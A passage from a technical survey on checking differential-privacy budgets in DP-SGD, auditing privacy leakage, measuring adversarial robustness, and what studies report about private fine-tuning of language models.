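With three seeds per setting, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between settings extends about 4.5 points either way, so the experiment would usually miss a true difference of 3 points. Adding test images can't make up for too few seeds, because it reduces only the uncertainty in each network's result.

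### Checking the privacy budget

The privacy budget must be calculated for the program that ran. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, correct a common mistake in this calculation. DP-SGD adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients and then divides by a batch size. The usual analysis covers the noisy sum and assumes the division does not weaken the privacy guarantee, which is true only if the divisor does not depend on the data.

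Many programs divide the noisy gradient sum by the expected batch size, which is the sampling rate times the number of records. Adding a record changes this divisor and so changes the size of the noise. With a sampling rate of 1, the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σC/4 for four records and σC/5 for five. An attacker who sees thousands of coordinates can tell the two cases apart even if the noise hides the fifth record's gradient well.

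With 60,000 records, the difference in noise level is only one part in 60,000, or about 0.0017%. In a network with 1.5 million weights, an attacker who could subtract the gradients could estimate the noise level from one step to within about 0.06%, which is far too coarse to detect that difference. But the estimate improves with every step, and after about 1,200 steps its typical error shrinks to the size of the difference.

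Wang and colleagues calculate that, in some cases, an attacker who detects a record half the time could have a false-alarm rate below 20% under the corrected guarantee. Under the usual analysis, that rate would have to be above 40%. They also audited four published implementations, three of them built on Opacus, Meta's library for private training. All four leaked more than the usual analysis allows. The audits covered only a single training step on datasets of four and five records, so they do not show how much a full-sized training run would leak.

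The problem disappears if the divisor is the same for both datasets, which a developer can ensure by setting it before looking at the data. The replacement convention also helps, because replacing a record leaves the expected batch size unchanged. An incorrect ε puts a network in the wrong place on a plot of robustness against privacy, although it doesn't change the network's robustness.

An audit can check the result. The auditor runs the training program many times on two neighbouring datasets, and an attack guesses which dataset produced each output. Let a and b be upper confidence limits on the attack's false-positive and false-negative rates. The true ε is then at least the larger of

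log((1 − δ − a)/b) and log((1 − δ − b)/a).

With a = 1%, b = 60% and negligible δ, the lower bound is log 40, or about 3.7, which would refute a stated budget of ε = 2. The number of runs limits how high a lower bound an audit can establish. Even with no wrong guesses in 10,000 runs on each dataset, the 95% confidence limits are about 0.037% and the lower bound is 7.9, so an audit of that size could not refute a stated ε of 8.

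Audits look for the worst case by testing unusually exposed records. LiRA, a membership-inference attack, would show how exposed ordinary records are if its results were reported at a low false-positive rate. A study that adds model inversion should choose in advance the judge that decides whether a reconstruction succeeded, because the reconstruction rate depends heavily on that choice.

### Measuring robustness

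The researcher should test every network with AutoAttack, the boundary attack and adversarial examples transferred from other networks. An image should count as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all three, which guards against mistaking gradient masking for robustness. The researcher should also record certified radii, margins, local input sensitivity and the robust generalisation gap.

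Measuring margins and sensitivity can help explain how noise does harm. Larger weights alone don't change the ratio of margin to sensitivity, but if noise turns the weights towards useless patterns, sensitivity grows faster than the margin.

Some of these measurements can disprove a stated limit, while others only estimate a quantity.

| Measurement | What it can refute | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
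| Audit | A stated ε that is too small | Leakage to the attack used |
| Robust accuracy | A claimed minimum at radius r | True robust accuracy, usually too high |
| Certified radius | A claim that a harmful change exists within it | Distance to the nearest error, usually too low |
| Local input sensitivity, found by search | A claimed Lipschitz constant that is too small | The true maximum, usually too low |
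| Robust generalisation gap | A stated ε, if the average gap exceeds its limit | Overfitting to attacks |

For example, an average gap of 30 percentage points would refute a claimed replacement budget of ε = 0.1, which allows only 5, but not one of ε = 1, which allows 46. The effects of clipping and noise are tendencies, and even tests on hundreds of networks can only estimate them for the data and architectures tested.

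### What researchers have measured on language models

No published study appears to have trained language models at several values of ε and then attacked them with adversarial inputs, though several have done part of this.

Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 and tested data extraction and membership inference. For the extraction test, they planted about 92 copies of a sentence containing a secret code, which made up 0.25% of the training samples. Private training greatly reduced leakage in both tests, but lowering ε further made little difference to membership inference. With that many copies, group privacy gives practically no guarantee even at ε = 1, so the code was better protected than the theory guarantees.

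*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of fine-tuning Pythia 1B, a model with a billion weights. Validation loss was kept similar across the methods, as a robustness study would also need to do. The table shows the average AUC for each method, which is the probability that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The stronger attack uses a shadow model fine-tuned in the same way as the target, and the weaker one uses only the original model.

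| Attack and fine-tuning data | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, data like the pre-training text | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Stronger, different data | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Weaker, data like the pre-training text | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Weaker, different data | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that ε = 8 leaves a real risk. But the values in the last column are higher than differential privacy should allow. If members and non-members come from the same distribution and the attack treats them alike, swapping a member with a non-member shows that the expected AUC is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), ignoring δ. At ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.525, or 0.55 if the privacy budget uses the add-or-remove convention. The stronger attack averaged 0.61 and 0.64, and reached 0.80 in one case. Either the training was less private than stated, or the attack exploited something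 other than membership, such as a difference between the two sets of texts. The same problem may inflate the results at ε = 8.

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found much less leakage. At ε = 3, 5 and 8, its membership attack had an AUC of about 0.49 to 0.50 on four models, and the study extracted no planted text, even text repeated 50 times. Marek and colleagues used different models and a different attack, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

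*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, at different values of ε and scored the factual accuracy of the text it generated. On both datasets, accuracy was lower at ε = 16 than without differential privacy, and lower still at ε = 8. The inputs were not adversarial, so this is closer to a loss of ordinary accuracy than of robustness.

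*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) measured both privacy and robustness in compressed language models, but did not use differential privacy. The compression replaced large weight matrices with products of smaller ones. It preserved the privacy of training data and generally improved robustness to altered text, but weakened the protection of personal details that users mentioned in conversation.

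When robustness is measured as the drop in accuracy from ordinary to adversarial text, the result depends on the starting accuracy. A model that falls from 90% to 60% drops 30 points and one that falls from 60% to 40% drops 20, yet both lose a third of their correct answers. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) avoids this problem by counting an attack's successes only on texts that the model classified correctly before the attack.

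### A perturbation radius for text

Words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the radius for text can be defined as the number of words an attacker may replace. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) gives each word a set of permitted substitutes, such as synonyms. If a sentence has 20 words and each has four substitutes, an attacker who may change all of them can write about 95 trillion versions. With a limit of two replacements, there are only 3,121, including the original. A program can check them all, which gives the exact robust accuracy.

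The radius can also be a distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) trains with changes of up to 0.0001 to each embedding coordinate (an ℓ∞ limit) and finds that realistic noise in text shifts many coordinates by small, similar amounts. PGD is easy to use with an embedding radius, but most points within the radius don't correspond to any actual text. A synonym's embedding may also lie outside the radius, so robustness to small embedding changes does not guarantee robustness to word substitution.

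Some text defences already use differential privacy, but they apply it to the input and do not protect training records. WordDP, by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), certifies classifiers against word substitution. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) explains that WordDP treats a sentence as the database and each word as a record, much as PixelDP treats pixels. *Differentially Private Adversarial Robustness Through Randomized Perturbations* (2020) uses a related privacy definition to replace words at random. On two classification tasks, retraining on the altered texts gave higher accuracy than a certified defence on both ordinary and adversarial inputs.

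A first experiment on language models could fine-tune one public model to classify text at several values of σ, then let an attacker replace two words. It could also test whether noise reduces robustness by comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In the Pythia experiments, LoRA trained about a million weights and full fine-tuning trained about a billion. With the same noise in each coordinate, the noise vector is about 32 times as long under full fine-tuning. If noise makes private models fragile, full fine-tuning should lose more robustness than LoRA at the same ε, and the difference should shrink when both use clipping but no noise.
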